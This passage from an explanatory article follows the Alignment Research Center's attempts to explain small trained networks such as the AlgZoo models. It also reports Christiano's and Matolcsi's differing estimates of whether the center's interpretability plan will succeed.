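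They did it by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple formula, and checking each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method fails for ten numbers. For the 432-parameter network, they looked for features instead. One of its 16 units roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They found clear roles for five units, but most of the other 11 have many connections and no obvious role. The small errors in these descriptions also add up, and the researchers could not use the descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy well.

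People could design a mechanism for this task that beats the trained one well before they could explain the trained one. The hand-built network for ten numbers has 22 units, more than the trained network, but its designers know what each unit does. This counts against the idea that finding a mechanism and explaining it are about equally hard. But it isn't a direct test of Christiano's bet, because the analysis was mostly manual and used finished weights, while he proposes an automatic search that tracks the network as it trains.

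In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that the center cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks in the sense it intends, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A reader claimed in reply to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the summary gives some reason for doubt, because it reports that the calculated accuracy matches a sampled one to six decimal places. Independent sampling would need tens of billions of lists to be that precise, so the calculation may have used the same samples as the check.

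The Alignment Research Center's overview says the center has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to describe a network's structure and feed it to an estimator. It says that good small examples would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag". Work on using explanations to detect tampering is mostly on hold, and nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

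### The odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates the two bets behind the plan. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result they have studied. He thinks the second, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, is probably false. The objection is to this second bet. The history of mathematics offers it some support, but in mathematics people did both the finding and the explaining.

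He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero when he left, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different exact tasks. Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance the center will know within 6 to 12 months.
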